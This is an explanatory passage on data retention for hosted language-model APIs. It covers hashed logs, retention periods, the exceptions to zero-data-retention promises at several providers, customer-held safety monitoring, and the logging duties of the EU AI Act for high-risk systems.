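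Hashing lets an operator compare texts without storing them, but an ordinary hash gives little protection to short or predictable text. A computer that calculates ten million hashes per second could try every eight-digit account number in ten seconds. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret, so the operator has to store the key separately from the log. A different key for each tenant also stops someone with the log from seeing that two tenants sent the same document, but it makes it harder for investigators to compare tenants.

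Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an optional feature that helps developers find out why a prompt missed the cache. The feature briefly stores hashes and estimated token counts to compare with the next request. It does not store the prompt or answer.

Short retention limits how much a thief can take, but an operator that deletes records too soon may lose the evidence of a slow fault. Cloudflare's leak lasted 13 days, and Anthropic took 30 days to fix its routing fault. If an operator keeps records for $r$ days and a fault runs for $d$ days before anyone investigates, the share of the period still on record is at most $r/d$. A seven-day log would have covered

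$$\frac{7}{13}\approx54\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{7}{30}\approx23\%$$

of those two periods. This favours keeping metadata for at least a month or two and deleting most content much sooner.

### What "zero data retention" covers

Providers offer some business customers "zero data retention" (ZDR), a promise not to store their prompts and answers after responding. The promise has exceptions, and providers treat cached keys and values differently.

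OpenAI normally keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Customers approved for zero data retention can keep their content out of those logs. OpenAI may still hold their encrypted attention keys and values, which it calls "application state" and lists as a limitation of zero data retention.

Anthropic holds its cache only in memory and does not count it as stored prompts or answers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists caching among the areas where customers must act to reach zero retention. It treats the durable part of the cache as storage at rest, which some customers' policies forbid, but is less clear on whether the part in memory also counts.

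| Provider | Keys and values it may hold | Monitoring data it may still keep |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted on local storage for up to 24 hours | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic | In memory until the entry expires | Classifier results, and flagged conversations for up to two years |
| Google Cloud | In memory and, for some models, in durable storage for up to 24 hours, unless the customer turns caching off | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days, except for customers with a master agreement |

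A customer with strict confidentiality duties should treat cached keys and values as retained data as long as they exist. The Cloudflare leak showed that a model can turn leftover keys and values back into readable text from other people's prompts. The distinction between a prompt and data computed from it matters in a contract but offers little protection if the data reaches the wrong request.

ZDR coverage also depends on the product and feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's ZDR never covered consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic excludes its consumer plans too. ZDR doesn't cover features that need storage. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days. Even under ZDR agreements, Anthropic stores safety classifier results as metadata to enforce its usage policy.

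The most capable models have stricter retention rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers sent to the Fable and Mythos models to be kept for at least 30 days by default, on every platform that offers them. Google Cloud therefore logs all traffic to these models for up to 30 days, and it does the same for several OpenAI models. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. It considers this consistent with zero data retention (ZDR) for customers with master agreements, because no Google employee reviews the data.

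Stored customer data helps Anthropic detect stolen customer credentials and attacks split across many requests, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Many customers in regulated industries accepted this reasoning but could not use a model that stored their data with Anthropic. Anthropic's alternative lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and warn the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not have to review the content.

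OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the system's automated checks look for patterns across related requests while the content stays in customer-controlled storage. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account.

These systems reduce how much content a provider holds, but they spread the evidence across many customers' storage. To investigate a leak between tenants, the provider might have to ask each affected customer for its part of the record. The provider's own metadata therefore matters more, because it may be the only record that covers both the sender and the recipient of the leaked text.

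### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. A tool that uses an LLM to screen job applicants is usually high-risk, but a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it uses the same model. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

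The EU AI Act specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not explicitly require a copy of every prompt and answer. Its requirement to log relevant events seems to cover the model, software version and route, since a change in any of them can alter the system's behaviour.

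These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards. Systems already on the market when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a new router or serving engine would count as a significant change.

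The company that provides a high-risk system and the organization that uses it must both keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. Each has to keep only the logs it controls. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the rule for users.

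A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model has to keep its own record of each request for six months, because the model provider's logs last only 30 days. It may also need a contract that requires the provider to share the serving engine's software version and cache data. A zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement with the provider does not remove the duty to keep these records.

The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office, the EU body that directly supervises some AI systems, order an operator to retain all data needed to assess compliance. Operators that delete logs automatically will need a way to suspend deletion if they receive such an order.
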